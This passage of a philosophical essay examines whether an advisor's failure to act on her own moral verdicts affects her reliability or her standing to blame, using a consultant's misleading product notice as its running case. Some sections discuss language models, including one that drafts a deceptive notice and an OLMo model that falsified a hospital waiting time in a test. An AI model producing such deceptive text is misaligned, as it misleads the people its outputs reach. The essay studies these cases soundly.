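This is difficult to apply to the language model. If Semler is right that such systems have no beliefs, then the model never believes its verdicts, including the ones it acts on. Its failure to act on a particular verdict would then not be a sign that it disbelieves that verdict, and users would have to judge its reliability in some other way.

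### Whether she grasps her reasons

The consultant might instead be like the beginner. Bina and colleagues describe understanding as both having the relevant information and grasping it, which includes being able to connect pieces of information and use them in different contexts. By this description, her notice looks like evidence that she didn't grasp her own reason. She had said that people who don't know of the fault can't protect themselves from it, but a week later she didn't apply this to the notice. Aristotle gives a similar example, in which a person knows that dry food is good for everyone but doesn't have, or doesn't use, the knowledge that the food in front of him is dry. An advisor who didn't apply her reason to the notice might also fail to apply it to the carpet.

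However, not using a reason is different from being unable to use it. The notice leaves out the one fact that would alarm customers and offers an inspection that could find the fault. Somebody who saw exactly why the thermostat mattered might well write such a notice, because hiding something effectively often requires a good grasp of its importance.

The director can find out more by varying the case. He could ask her whether the firm must also warn people who bought the heater second-hand, and whether it would have the same duty if the fault only made the heater switch itself off. Her reason applies to the second-hand buyers, who are in the same danger, but not to a fault that endangers nobody. If she sees this, she understands the reason well enough to advise on it, but if she just repeats that customers have a right to know, she may have learned the phrase without understanding the reason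 behind it.

People who act well but explain badly are the best evidence that conduct can show moral understanding. Bina and colleagues quote Sliwa's example of Julie, an honest and kind person who does the right thing in every situation. When pressed for a reason, she might shrug and say that it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa thinks that Julie has deep moral understanding. If so, good conduct can show that a person grasps reasons she can't put into words. Some philosophers go further and hold that it takes virtue even to notice which facts matter. But bad conduct is weaker evidence that a person lacks understanding. It is hard to explain why Julie would keep doing the right thing unless she was responding to the right features of each situation, but someone who understood her duty could easily neglect it for money.

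### Whether her interests also bend her verdicts

The drunk's condition suggests a fault that comes and goes. Aristotle says that pleasure and pain can destroy judgments about what to do but don't affect others, such as the judgment that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. Cholbi discusses a more ordinary example, the saying that a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client. The lawyer is as expert as ever, but his counsel may be less reliable because he is too close to the matter.

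So the contract that led the consultant to write a misleading notice might also lead her to give a misleading verdict. This is the most plausible account of how her conduct bears on her judgment, because it doesn't require her to be insincere or obtuse. The director can also use it to predict which way she will err. He should suspect that she is trying to please him if she says the firm owes the family nothing, but her interest in the contract is unlikely to be the reason if she tells him to pay. And if he asks her about a dispute between two firms she has no dealings with, the notice gives him little reason to doubt her answer.

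But the gap between her verdicts and her actions is poor evidence that her interests distort her verdicts. If the contract had distorted her verdict about the thermostat, she would have said that the firm could keep quiet, and her notice would have matched her verdict. Aristotle makes a similar distinction between weakness and vice. The weak-willed person acts wrongly out of passion but doesn't come to believe that he is right, so he keeps "the best thing in him", the principle from which he should reason. The vicious person believes in what he does, and Aristotle compares him to a city that uses its laws but has wicked ones. A director who insisted that an advisor always act on her verdicts might end up with one who is vicious in this sense.

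Cholbi's defenders could fairly reply that the consultant had nothing to lose by giving her verdict. She may not have thought about the contract until she had to write something that customers would read. If so, her correct verdict doesn't show that her judgment holds up under pressure. The director would learn more from verdicts the consultant gave when the honest answer was likely to lose her money.

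### If expertise is only reliability

All three inferences are meant to show that an advisor with a gap is more likely to be wrong. Other philosophers say that only this could count against her expertise. According to Lohmar, common definitions such as those of Julia Driver and Sarah McGrath more or less equate moral expertise with superior reliability. McGrath also considers whether an expert must reach some high absolute level of reliability, and Lohmar mentions 75 percent as an illustration. On either version, what the expert does with her answers is irrelevant, so Cholbi's indifferent expert would be a real expert.

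Cholbi reports that Driver compares moral expertise to expertise in a language. A fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet can all be experts in the same language, and a person can be one without being the others. Someone who wants to know whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't need a poet. Sreenivasan, who defends deferring to people who know what is right, thinks it makes no difference whether we call them experts. Casey Hall, in *The Impossibility of Hypocritical Advice*, likewise argues that the weight of advice depends on what the advisor knows. People follow a dietitian's advice on diet because she knows the subject, but they may ignore her advice about cars.

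Bina and colleagues reply to Cholbi that judging well doesn't necessarily lead to acting well, unless one accepts a strong form of internalism that they find indefensible. This doesn't quite refute him, because he could accept that many people make moral judgments without being moved by them and still refuse to call any of them experts. They also argue that judging well and acting well belong to different areas of life, since advisors deal with rare and complicated problems, while good conduct is mostly a matter of everyday decisions and lasting relationships. That may be true of a hospital ethicist, but it doesn't apply to the consultant, whose verdict and notice were about the same thermostat.

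Their positive view is more persuasive. They think that a community needs both people who can help others with hard moral problems and people who set an example, and that someone can do one well without the other. If they are right, Cholbi's disagreement with Driver and McGrath is largely about who deserves the name "expert". A director's advisor can be reliable without deserving that name.

Part of Cholbi's and Aristotle's view would still hold as a claim about whom to admire. Bina and colleagues note that people learning to be good need role models, both to show them what good conduct looks like and to motivate them to persist. A young employee who wants to learn how to be honest with customers when sales are poor shouldn't learn it from the consultant. Her unfitness as a role model is a serious failing, but it doesn't make her verdict about the carpet wrong.

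The view may also be defensible as a claim about probabilities. People who care about doing right may put more effort into finding out what is right, so advisors who act on their verdicts may be correct slightly more often than those who don't. The effect is probably weak, because many other things make a person reliable. Lohmar imagines an average person who wonders how much to give to charity and gains, one by one, the advantages of a moral philosopher: plenty of time to think, access to what others have written, the skill to assess their arguments, and colleagues who criticize her views. Each should make her more accurate, and she could have them all without giving anything to charity.

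Such a sign also matters less as the director learns more about the consultant's verdicts. If she has correctly answered nearly all of twenty questions on which he and the family's lawyer agree, her answers are better evidence than the notice. He would still need to ask whether she had anything to lose by answering those questions honestly, as she may with the carpet.

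## The view that a gap costs standing and leaves reliability alone

On this view, an advisor's failure to act on her own verdicts affects only her standing. By writing the misleading notice, the consultant lost the standing to blame people for hiding faults, but her verdicts are as likely to be correct as before. The salesman who had hidden a defect could refuse to take a scolding from her even if she answered all twenty of the director's test questions correctly.

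### True blame from the wrong person

Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, quotes G. A. Cohen's list of three ways to silence a critic. One can deny having done the thing, justify or excuse it, or attack the critic's standing to condemn it. The third reply need not dispute anything the critic has said. In Cohen's example, Shapiro asks Goldstein why he missed the club last night, and Goldstein answers that Shapiro missed it twice last week. Shapiro's complaint may be sound, but he is no longer in a position to press it.

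Todd distinguishes the reply "who are you to blame me?" from "mind your own business". In Todd's example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner. Ian might tell his friend Julius, who never does such things, to stay out of it. Keegan, who treats his own partner the same way, also deserves the reply "who are you to blame me?" Todd thinks that Julius may at least be silently indignant, but that Keegan has no right even to silent indignation. Keegan can't regain his standing to blame Ian by proving that Ian interrupts people, because nobody has denied it.

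Cohen thinks that people can also lose standing by being involved in the wrong themselves. If the director signed the heater notice without reading it, he is badly placed to reproach the consultant for it, although a customer could still do so.

A journal referee suggested to Todd that nothing is wrong with Keegan's indignation, and that his only fault is feeling none toward himself. Todd answers with the example of a colleague who never replies to emails on time and never blames himself for it. This is annoying, but more so when he complains about someone else's late reply. The example shows that people mind the complaint itself, but not that the colleague has lost the right to make it. Philosophers disagree about what could take that right away.

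### Equality of persons

R. Jay Wallace's 2010 explanation starts from everyone's interest in avoiding blame. If the consultant scolds the salesman and lets herself off, she protects her own interest but not his, although they did the same thing. She also shows more concern for his customers than for the people she misled. Wallace concludes that hypocritical blame violates the equality of persons, which he considers fundamental to morality.

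Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, agree that equality is the key. But they think Wallace's explanation covers only blame that affects its target, while people can also blame hypocritically in private. They add that showing hypocritical blame to be wrong is not enough to show that the hypocrite has no right to blame. Their own argument is meant to supply the missing step:

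1. A hypocrite about some norm is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not herself, and has no good reason for the difference.
2. Anyone with that disposition rejects the impartiality of morality where that norm is concerned.
3. Rejecting impartiality means rejecting the equality of persons.
4. The equality of persons is what gives each of us the right to blame others in the first place.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
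6. So the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm.

They support the fifth step with the case of a son who disowns his parents and returns years later to demand his inheritance. His claim depends on a relationship he has rejected.

In this argument, standing to blame depends on how someone is disposed to blame, not on her record. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who keeps lying out of weakness of will and feels awful every time. She may blame other liars, because she blames herself just as readily. If the consultant feels as guilty about the heater notice as she is angry with the salesman, she too keeps her standing.

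The comparison with the son is not very close, though, because he knew he was breaking with his family. The consultant may sincerely believe that everyone is equal and not have noticed that she is excusing herself. Fritz and Miller say she rejects equality implicitly, but it isn't obvious that people can forfeit a right without noticing.

In *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame*, Tierney discusses a different objection, raised by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. A "hypercrite" is harder on himself than on others. For example, Adrian blames himself severely for stealing $10 from a rich person, but only mildly disapproves when Beth steals everything a poor person owns. He treats people unequally for no good reason, just as a hypocrite does. Yet Beth can hardly dismiss his mild disapproval by saying that he is too hard on himself. So, Lippert-Rasmussen argues, denying equality can't be the reason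 a hypocrite loses her standing.

This is a serious problem for Fritz and Miller, because their argument seems to apply to anyone who rejects equality in either direction. Wallace can answer it more easily, because a complaint about unequal treatment belongs to the person who is treated worse, and Adrian treats himself worse. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* also defends the equality account, against three lines of criticism.

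### Commitment to the norm

Todd argues that people lack the standing to blame only when they lack a certain kind of commitment to morality. He applies this to Cohen's cases of involvement too, so helping with a wrong removes standing only if it shows that the helper isn't committed to the values that condemn it. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly suggests that hypocrites aren't serious about the norms they enforce. This fits the consultant well, because if she hides faults when that benefits her and scolds others for hiding them, she is demanding that they follow a rule she doesn't seem to care about.

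But some hypocrites do care. *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* (Rossi 2018) discusses Ted Haggard, an evangelical preacher who publicly opposed same-sex marriage while secretly having sex with a man. Rossi imagines that Haggard truly believed what he preached and blamed himself intensely in private. Haggard would still have been a hypocrite, but Fritz and Miller's definition wouldn't count him as one. Molière's Tartuffe, who fakes piety to get ahead, is a different problem for their definition. He only pretends to care about other people's sins, so he doesn't really blame anyone for them.

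Rossi therefore defines hypocrisy by how a person presents herself. A person is a hypocrite about a norm if she is responsible for failing to live up to it, is disposed to express commitment to it, and is unwilling, without good reason, to accept blame from others for the failure. Accepting blame here means putting up with it, not just agreeing that it is fair. Haggard may have agreed in private that he deserved blame, but he hid what he was doing to avoid being blamed.

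If Haggard also lost his standing, as Rossi thinks, then a lack of belief in the norm can't fully explain the loss of standing. Todd could reply that a real commitment includes being ready to answer for one's failures in public. That reply is reasonable, but it makes Todd's account harder to distinguish from Rossi's.

Hypercrisy is also a difficulty for this view. Tierney imagines a man who punishes himself for every white lie out of self-loathing but hardly minds when other people deceive each other. He isn't serious about honesty, yet if he objected to someone's serious deceit, that person couldn't dismiss him as a hypocrite.

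### Undermined moral authority

Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, describe a moral authority as someone whose judgments a community takes especially seriously, such as a priest, a wise grandparent or an experienced colleague. Such people do for morality roughly what political authorities do for the law. They influence what the group takes the rules to be, decide borderline cases, and punish with disapproval that others copy. On this account, a hypocrite has undermined her claim to this role through a mismatch, usually between what she says and what she does.

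One explanation of the anger that hypocrites provoke compares moral talk to a "buy now, pay later" scheme. We can't watch everyone all the time, so we usually give people credit for living by the standards they voice. They get our esteem immediately and have to justify it later through their conduct. The consultant gained some esteem when she told the director that the firm must inform its customers, and she had to justify it when she wrote the notice.

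Isserow and Klein hold that moral authority is practical as well as epistemic. People treat a moral authority's word as a guide to action, not merely as information about their duties, and they expect that person both to judge well and to live decently. A single lapse can therefore damage a claim to authority without showing that any judgment was false. If a friend with a wardrobe full of furs criticizes someone for buying a mink coat, she may be right and have good reasons, but she isn't in a position to condemn anyone.

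Of the three accounts, theirs least supports a clean split between standing and reliability. They think an animal-rights campaigner who secretly eats bacon may lose some trust as a judge, because a person who doesn't take the cause seriously might be careless about which products are free of cruelty. Similarly, the notice might make the director wonder whether the consultant will think hard about the burned carpet. But her loss of authority doesn't settle whether she will, and he can check by asking her to explain her answer.

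### Bell's doubts about standing

Macalester Bell denies that hypocrites lack the standing to blame. Nobody thinks people lose the right to blame by being mean, petty or arrogant about it, and she sees no reason to treat hypocrisy differently. She also argues that hypocritical blame can still teach and motivate, since we can learn from the morally corrupt. And if only people who had never done anything similar could blame others, hardly anyone could.

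The last point fails against Fritz and Miller because their condition allows Nina to blame other liars despite her record. They reply to the first point that a hypocrite makes an exception of herself by definition, whereas a petty or arrogant person need not. In *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame* (Fritz and Miller, 2019), they argue that no rival account explains this difference. They also say that Bell's appeal to the lessons of hypocritical blame confuses the value of blaming with the right to blame. Someone might do a lot of good by watering the plants in a neighbor's garden and still have no right to be there.

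That distinction is sound, but it helps only if people have a right to blame that they can lose, and Bell can say that we don't need such a right to explain what is wrong with hypocrites. Brunero's position in *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements* partly supports her. He accepts that there is a moral requirement against hypocrisy, but argues that it forbids only the combination of criticizing others for something and doing it oneself, so one can comply by dropping the criticism or by changing one's conduct. If the members of a criminal gang are all doing wrong, each should stop, and each should criticize the others. A member's plan to carry on gives him no serious moral reason to keep quiet. Likewise, the consultant's notice gives her no serious reason to ignore what the salesman did.

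It matters little to the director which side is right. If Bell is right, the consultant lost even less because of the notice than the defenders of standing believe.

An apology can restore an advisor's standing without making her verdicts more accurate. The consultant might tell the salesman, "I did the same thing with the heaters, and I was wrong." If she means it and is ready to take the blame, Fritz and Miller would give her back her standing, and Rossi would no longer call her a hypocrite. Isserow and Klein think that admitting one is in no position to criticize can make one's criticism less of a condemnation. But the apology doesn't make her any better at working out what a firm owes for a carpet.

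### Hall's argument about advice

The director asked the consultant to advise him, not to blame anybody. In *The Impossibility of Hypocritical Advice*, Hall uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of reason to argue that hypocrisy can't spoil advice the way it spoils blame.

A third-personal reason exists whether or not anyone states it. A person's future health is a reason for her to choose a salad over a burger, even if she has never thought about it. A second-personal reason exists only because someone with authority has addressed it to another person. Students have no reason to write a particular essay until their teacher assigns it, and a restaurant has no reason to make a pizza until a customer orders one.

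From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Advice only points out third-personal reasons, so an advisor needs knowledge.
2. Blame demands an answer, such as an excuse or an apology, and so creates a second-personal reason. A blamer needs the authority to make that demand.
3. Among moral equals, that authority depends on being committed to the norm in question.
4. Hypocrisy shows a lack of commitment, so it defeats the demand.
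5. It doesn't in itself show a lack of knowledge, so it leaves the advice as good as it was.

The two kinds of authority also fail in different ways. If a patient doubts a dietitian, she can ask another one whether salad is better for her. A student who rejects the teacher's authority to set an essay can't get a second opinion on whether the essay is due, because the reason for writing it came from the teacher.

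Hall thinks people talk about hypocritical advice because they confuse advice with demands. In one experiment, more than half of the respondents called a father hypocritical for telling his 17-year-old son not to drink or smoke pot, since he had done both at that age. But the father's words could be a demand or guidance, and only the demand depends on his standing.

Hall's clearest case is a man who has smoked for thirty years and advises others not to. He may have no standing to blame other smokers, but he knows what smoking does to people. Wallace says such advisors might openly admit that they failed to follow their own advice, and offer their regret as something the listener should weigh. Hall also cites Matthew's gospel, where Jesus says that the scribes and Pharisees don't practice what they preach, but tells his listeners to do as they say anyway.

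The smoker shows that someone can act against good advice and still be worth hearing. But he is an unusually favorable example, because his habit taught him something. Hall goes too far in giving the smoker's advice more credence than that of non-smoking doctors, because thirty years of smoking teach a man about his own cough but not about how often smokers get cancer. The consultant learned nothing about the duty to warn customers by failing to warn them, unless she now regrets it. The distinction between advice and blame helps her only by removing an objection, and doesn't give the director any positive reason to believe her.

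Rossi describes a case that seems to contradict Hall, in which a lecherous priest counsels teenagers against sex before marriage. He never blames them, and he asks others to treat them with compassion. He only gives advice, yet he is surely a hypocrite. Hall can accept that he is, because Hall's argument is about whether the listener may reject the reason the priest offers. If the advice was good, the priest's private life doesn't make it bad. Rossi also notes that advice attracts the charge of hypocrisy mainly because it suggests that the advisor lives by it. Wallace's repentant smoker removes that suggestion by being honest about himself.

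### The burger wrapper

The hardest case for Hall is one Hall describes, in which a patient whose dietitian has just recommended salad notices a fast-food wrapper in the office bin. The patient thinks that if the reason for eating salad isn't good enough for the dietitian, it isn't good enough for her. Perhaps the dietitian doesn't know why salad is better, only that a good dietitian would recommend it.

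Hall replies that the patient's complaint would then be about ignorance. The wrapper matters only as a sign that the dietitian doesn't know her subject, and an ignorant dietitian who ate nothing but salad would be no better. Someone who is still learning a norm, by contrast, may blame others for breaking it, because holding people to account is one of the ways we grow up morally, while a hypocrite who knows the norm perfectly well has no standing to do so. So hypocrisy takes away a blamer's standing when ignorance wouldn't, but it doesn't discredit an advisor any more than ignorance already would.

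This is a good argument for dropping the phrase "hypocritical advice", but not for ignoring the wrapper. The patient wants to know whether to eat the salad, and it doesn't matter to her whether philosophers classify her doubt under hypocrisy or ignorance.

Hall doesn't consider the possibility that the dietitian knows her subject very well and thinks one burger makes almost no difference. If so, and if the wrapper is hers rather than the receptionist's, it gives the patient some evidence that the reason to avoid a burger is weak. The heater notice is poor evidence that the consultant thinks the duty to inform customers is weak, because the contract gave her a motive to neglect even a strong duty.

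### When "you do it too" is a fair reply

Logicians call it the *tu quoque* fallacy, from the Latin for "you too", when someone infers from a person's failings that her judgments must be faulty. Isserow and Klein, who draw on work by Scott Aikin, treat this inference as a mistake but allow that some arguments from hypocrisy are reasonable. Four replies that begin with the consultant's notice show the difference:

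- "You hid a fault too, so hiding mine was fine." This is the fallacy. Two people can both be wrong.
- "You hid a fault too, so don't scold me." This challenges her standing and is fair if she really is a hypocrite.
- "You hid a fault too, so perhaps the rule asks too much of people." Isserow and Klein accept this kind of argument, because it relies on a further premise, that a standard may be too demanding if even those who preach it can't meet it. It is weak here, since the consultant could have met the standard by adding one sentence about the thermostat.
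- "She hid a fault, so why should we trust her about the carpet?" The director might say this to a colleague. It is fair if the notice gives some reason to doubt her sincerity or her competence, but he has to say what that reason is.

It also matters whether the listener has to rely on the speaker. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai contrast two ways Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining. He can say so, and she can take his word for it, or he can point at the window, and she can look for herself. If she looks, his honesty makes no difference. In another case, Rahij jokes, as he always does, that Sonja messed up the statistics in her new paper. She thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake.

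The consultant gave the director a reason for her verdict about the thermostat, and he could assess that reason himself, so replying "you do it too" would be beside the point. If she tells him only that, in her experience, the firm owes the family nothing, he is relying on her, so doubts about her sincerity or knowledge are relevant.

Yaure argues in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?* that even a reply that attacks only standing begins a conversation through which both sides can better understand the supposed wrong. If the salesman asks the consultant how his case differs from hers, she has to look for a difference. She may find that his defect was dangerous and obvious while hers was neither. With a heater that scorches carpets, she is more likely to find that there is no difference and they were both wrong.

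### Whether an AI system has standing to lose

If the language model that wrote the misleading notice later scolded an employee for hiding a defect, the employee might well call it a hypocrite. Whether the charge makes sense depends on which account of standing is correct.

Fritz and Miller hold that people have the right to blame simply because they are persons, whether or not they are virtuous. When a jail in Brooklyn lost power in January 2019 and the warden left it off for a week in the freezing cold, the prisoners had a right to be angry with him, whatever crimes they had committed. A language model would share this right only if it were a person. If it isn't one, it never had a right to blame the employee, so it couldn't have lost that right by writing the notice. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) connects special demands of respect with beings who have dignity, and argues that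 dealing with chatbots can offend human dignity, as when a helpdesk secretly uses one in place of an employee. A model that scolds people as though it were their equal might be another example.

Commitment doesn't obviously require being human. In *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, Rossi describes a commitment as a judgment that something is good or required, and at least some motivation to act accordingly for that reason. An AI system with both could have standing on Todd's account, and could lose it. If Semler is right that the systems of the time had no mental states, they had neither the judgment nor the motivation.

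However, models are good at looking committed. They can praise honesty in one conversation and apologize for a misleading notice in the next, so they may seem to accept blame more readily than Haggard did. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce text that looks like an apology because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to think they aren't agents who can apologize. If so, a model's apology can't restore its standing the way the consultant's might.

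Isserow and Klein's account is the easiest to extend to AI. They apply the charge of hypocrisy to countries, companies and political parties without deciding whether these have attitudes. Calling a government hypocritical mainly means that people shouldn't take its lofty pronouncements seriously. If a firm's employees treat a model as a moral authority, its misleading notices could undermine that authority, whether or not it has a mind. The fit is imperfect because Isserow and Klein also say that only a good person deserves to be a moral authority, and a model may not be a person.

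Sometimes the company behind the model is the better target for a charge of hypocrisy. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that AI is a tool built by people with interests, often corporate ones, and that treating it as a moral agent helps them avoid responsibility. A developer that advertises its model's honesty while knowing that the model drafts deceptive notices is a hypocrite in the ordinary sense.

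Many of the gaps researchers find in models involve imaginary choices. The OLMo model in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, for example, falsified a hospital's waiting time only in a test. In *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, Isserow examines the suggestion that blame is hypocritical if the blamer would do the same thing in the other person's situation, even if they never have. If that is right, and if a model could blame at all, a test result might be enough to make its blame of a real hospital clerk for the same act hypocritical. If only actual misconduct counts, the test does not affect the model's standing to blame.

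On Hall's account, anyone can point out that someone is blameworthy, but only a fellow member of the moral community may blame him and hold him to account. An outsider can therefore still give advice. So the model's lack of standing is no reason to ignore what it says about the carpet. Nor is its misleading notice, unless the notice is evidence that the model's answers are less likely to be right. The notice is a very good reason not to let the model write to customers unsupervised, but writing to customers is a different job from giving advice.

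### What deference requires

If the firm owes the family for the carpet, it owed them the money before the director asked anyone. When he takes the consultant's word for this, he needs her to be right and to be telling him what she thinks, or at least what a reliable source would say. He doesn't need her to have a right to demand anything of him. This is true even if her advice leads him to pay, because the reason for paying is still the firm's debt.

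Isserow and Klein might object that people don't treat moral authorities merely as sources of information. That is true of a priest or grandparent whose approval matters to us. But they also repeat David Estlund's warning against confusing experts with bosses, since knowing a lot doesn't entitle someone to give orders. It would be the same confusion to conclude that someone knows little because they aren't entitled to give orders.

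Obedience does require authority, but often a kind that hypocrisy doesn't weaken. Hall's teacher can set an essay deadline because of the teacher's position in the university. Students may grumble if the teacher is always late with the grading, but they still have to meet the deadline. Similarly, if the firm had made the consultant its compliance officer, with the power to stop a product from leaving the warehouse, the staff would have to obey her order to hold back the heaters even after reading her notice, at least until the firm removed her. A firm could give a model the same power, and staff who obeyed the model would be following the firm's rule. Moral blame among equals doesn't rest on an office, so the blamer's own conduct matters much more.

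The consultant's greatest loss is in moral leadership. Isserow and Klein point out that respected members of a university department help determine whether everyone else treats harassment as trivial or serious. The consultant, already a poor role model, would be a poor choice to guide how seriously the firm's staff take wrongdoing.

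## The view that a gap need not be a fault in the advisor's judgment

The German Catholic philosopher Max Scheler won many admirers in the early twentieth century with his moral and religious writing. He also had predatory affairs with students, which cost him the right to teach in Germany. *Does It Matter If Ethicists Walk the Walk?* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) repeats the story that when a distressed admirer asked Scheler about the discrepancy, he replied, "The sign that points to Boston doesn't have to go there."

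If Scheler was right, the director can ignore the heater notice when he asks the consultant about the carpet. Some other philosophers defend people with gaps for nearly the opposite reason. They think a person's conduct is sometimes better evidence about what is right than the person's own verdict. On their view, an advisor who doesn't act on a verdict may be doing the right thing.

### Scholars, not saints

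Schwitzgebel uses "Schelerian separation" for the view that an ethicist's private conduct is irrelevant to assessing her academic work. He thinks the view is too simple, but he makes a good case for it. To keep hypocrisy out of the discussion, he imagines a professor named Diane, who tells her students that Peter Singer's arguments for vegetarianism are sound and that eating meat is wrong. She also tells them that she eats it herself, so she misleads nobody when she goes to the cafeteria after class for a cheeseburger. We can suppose she sincerely thinks that she should give up meat, all things considered.

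Diane could say that her job is to assess arguments, teach them and publish what she finds. People use a chemist's results without asking how she lives. Singer's academic critics likewise examine his arguments rather than what he eats.

An ethicist might also have good reason to mistrust her own conclusions. Some philosophers argue that it is wrong to have children. Schwitzgebel imagines one who defends this view in journals but is a loving mother of three, and he is glad that she keeps her philosophy separate from her home life. If common sense is a better guide to daily life than academic ethics, the gap between her argument and her conduct is a result of good judgment. But the gap also gives other people a reason not to defer to her. She evidently doesn't trust her argument enough to act on it, so her published conclusion is closer to a hypothesis than a verdict.

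The defence that matters most to the director is about bias. Schwitzgebel says that if his children's college fund were at stake, he would be highly motivated to avoid the conclusion that he must give it away. Someone who doesn't have to act on a conclusion can follow the argument wherever it leads. Regina Rini goes further in a comment on Schwitzgebel's earlier post, *On Whether the Job of an Ethicist Is Only to Theorize about Morality* (2012). She points out that people act on their community's morals without thinking, and that to question those morals they have to detach their thinking from their behavior. A gap between theory and practice may therefore be psychologically necessary for doing moral philosophy at all. She suggests a division of labor in which most people live by the accepted standards while a few question them, with any benefit appearing in society as a whole.

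The consultant's first verdict therefore seems more reliable, since she had nothing to lose by giving it. The director can try to recreate those conditions when he asks about the carpet, for example by paying her in advance and telling her that someone else will deal with the family. A language model has no money at stake, but an employee's mention of poor sales in the prompt may still slant its answer, so the director should keep such remarks out.

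However, an advisor who bears no burden from her conclusions loses only the motive to avoid demanding ones. She may still want to impress people with her high standards, and she has less reason to notice when a supposed duty is excessive. The consultant, for example, could tell the firm to pay the family ten times the price of the carpet without spending any of her own money.

### What one learns by living by a principle

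Complete separation between ethicists' theories and their lives would be strange. In his 2012 post, Schwitzgebel points out that it would lead us to expect ethicists who advocate vegetarianism to eat as many cheeseburgers as everyone else. He thinks we should expect some effort to bring life and theory together, although his surveys have found that ethicists behave no better than other professors.

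His more interesting objection, in *One Reason to Walk the Walk* (Schwitzgebel, 2023), concerns what a principle means. The slogan "kindness is everything" doesn't settle whether it is kind for a teacher to give a weak student the C-minus he deserves. People find out what they mean by such a principle by applying it case by case, and their own lives are the best source of cases. Kant never married, so if he said "don't deceive your spouse", it would be unclear how much he had thought about what that involves. A father-in-law who has been happily married for sixty years could mean something quite specific by the same words, because he has had to work out which omissions count as deception and how much frankness a marriage needs.

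Conduct can also show what someone meant by a principle. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, and he owned slaves. One of Schwitzgebel's readers asks whether Jefferson violated his principle or whether his conduct shows that he never meant it to cover black people. If he never meant it to, there was no gap between his principle and his conduct, but the principle was much worse than it sounds.

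The consultant's reason for her verdict shows that she meant more than that the firm must write to its customers, because a letter that hides the fault protects nobody. So we can't make her notice fit her verdict by reading the verdict that narrowly. A vaguer verdict, such as that the firm should "treat the family fairly", would be harder to pin down, and the director should then ask her to name a sum.

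Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers*, a reply to Schwitzgebel, adds that living by a principle provides evidence about whether it is correct, because what it is like to follow the principle, which the post calls "moral qualia", helps us judge how plausible it is. A philosopher who never tries it lacks that evidence. One reader tells of a woman who asked Gandhi to tell her son to stop eating sugar. Gandhi told her to come back in three days, and explained afterwards that he had still been eating sugar. He may have just wanted the standing to give the advice, but if he wanted to find out how hard it was to follow, he was collecting evidence for it.

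Living by a principle gives a person only limited evidence about it. They learn what following it requires in one life, which may be unusually easy or hard, and someone who has sacrificed a lot for a principle may be reluctant to find out that it was wrong. Many advisors also have to speak about things they can't try. Schwitzgebel agrees that ethicists who write about war or the design of AI systems can't easily live by their conclusions. He expects their claims to be less worked out, but not useless.

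Daily Nous also questions whether moral philosophers should give verdicts at all. On this view, they should lay out the possible answers and the arguments for each without endorsing any. An advisor who did this would have no verdict to fall short of. She would also leave the director to decide about the carpet himself, which may be good for him but isn't what he asked for.

*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) argues that a person fully believes something only if she lives accordingly. If so, Diane doesn't fully believe that eating meat is wrong. Her students might still learn the truth from her, just as the students of Lackey's creationist teacher learn about evolution from someone who doesn't believe in it.

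### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known case of conduct that is better than the verdict comes from a novel. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode in which Huck, a boy from the slave state of Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience troubles him. He asks himself what Jim's owner, Miss Watson, ever did to him to deserve such bad treatment. He decides to turn Jim in, and at once feels "light as a feather". As Huck paddles toward the shore, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two men hunting runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says that the man is white. He goes back to the raft convinced that he has been weak and has done wrong.

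Bennett describes Huck Finn's dilemma over turning Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He notes that all of Huck's arguments favor turning Jim in. Huck can explain why he owes it to Miss Watson, but his only reason against it is that the thought makes him sick. Anyone who judged by how well Huck could justify himself would have told him to follow his verdict and turn Jim in.

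Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call such cases inverse akrasia, which Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* explains as akrasia in which the act is better than the one the person judged best. But this definition covers many people who deserve no credit. If Huck had kept quiet because the men frightened him, he would still have done the right thing against his own judgment, but nobody should copy what he did next. Arpaly and Schroeder make the stronger claim that Jim's humanity moves Huck, although he doesn't recognize it as a moral reason. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* similarly reserves the term for people who do the right thing for the right reasons and so deserve praise.

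Holton doubts that Huck is a case of inverse akrasia. For later public readings of the episode, Twain added a line in which Huck says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If that is how Twain understood him, Huck didn't act against his verdict, because he no longer had one. Holton accepts that people often do right against their own mistaken judgment. But he thinks people rarely act for a good moral reason without having any idea that it is one, since they like to think well of themselves and would usually notice.

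If Holton is right, some apparent gaps are signs of doubt. An advisor who says "the firm must pay" and then hesitates to write the cheque may be much less certain than she sounded. So before the director decides whether to believe the consultant's words or her conduct, he could ask her how sure she was.

Bennett doesn't think people should always follow their sympathies. He describes a mother whose sick child screams and clings to her when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to her pity and kept the doctor away, she would probably be doing wrong. Principles can also guide people when they are angry, mean or depressed and their sympathies are weak. Bennett advises people to let their principles and sympathies correct each other. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and came close to pacifism after seeing men die.

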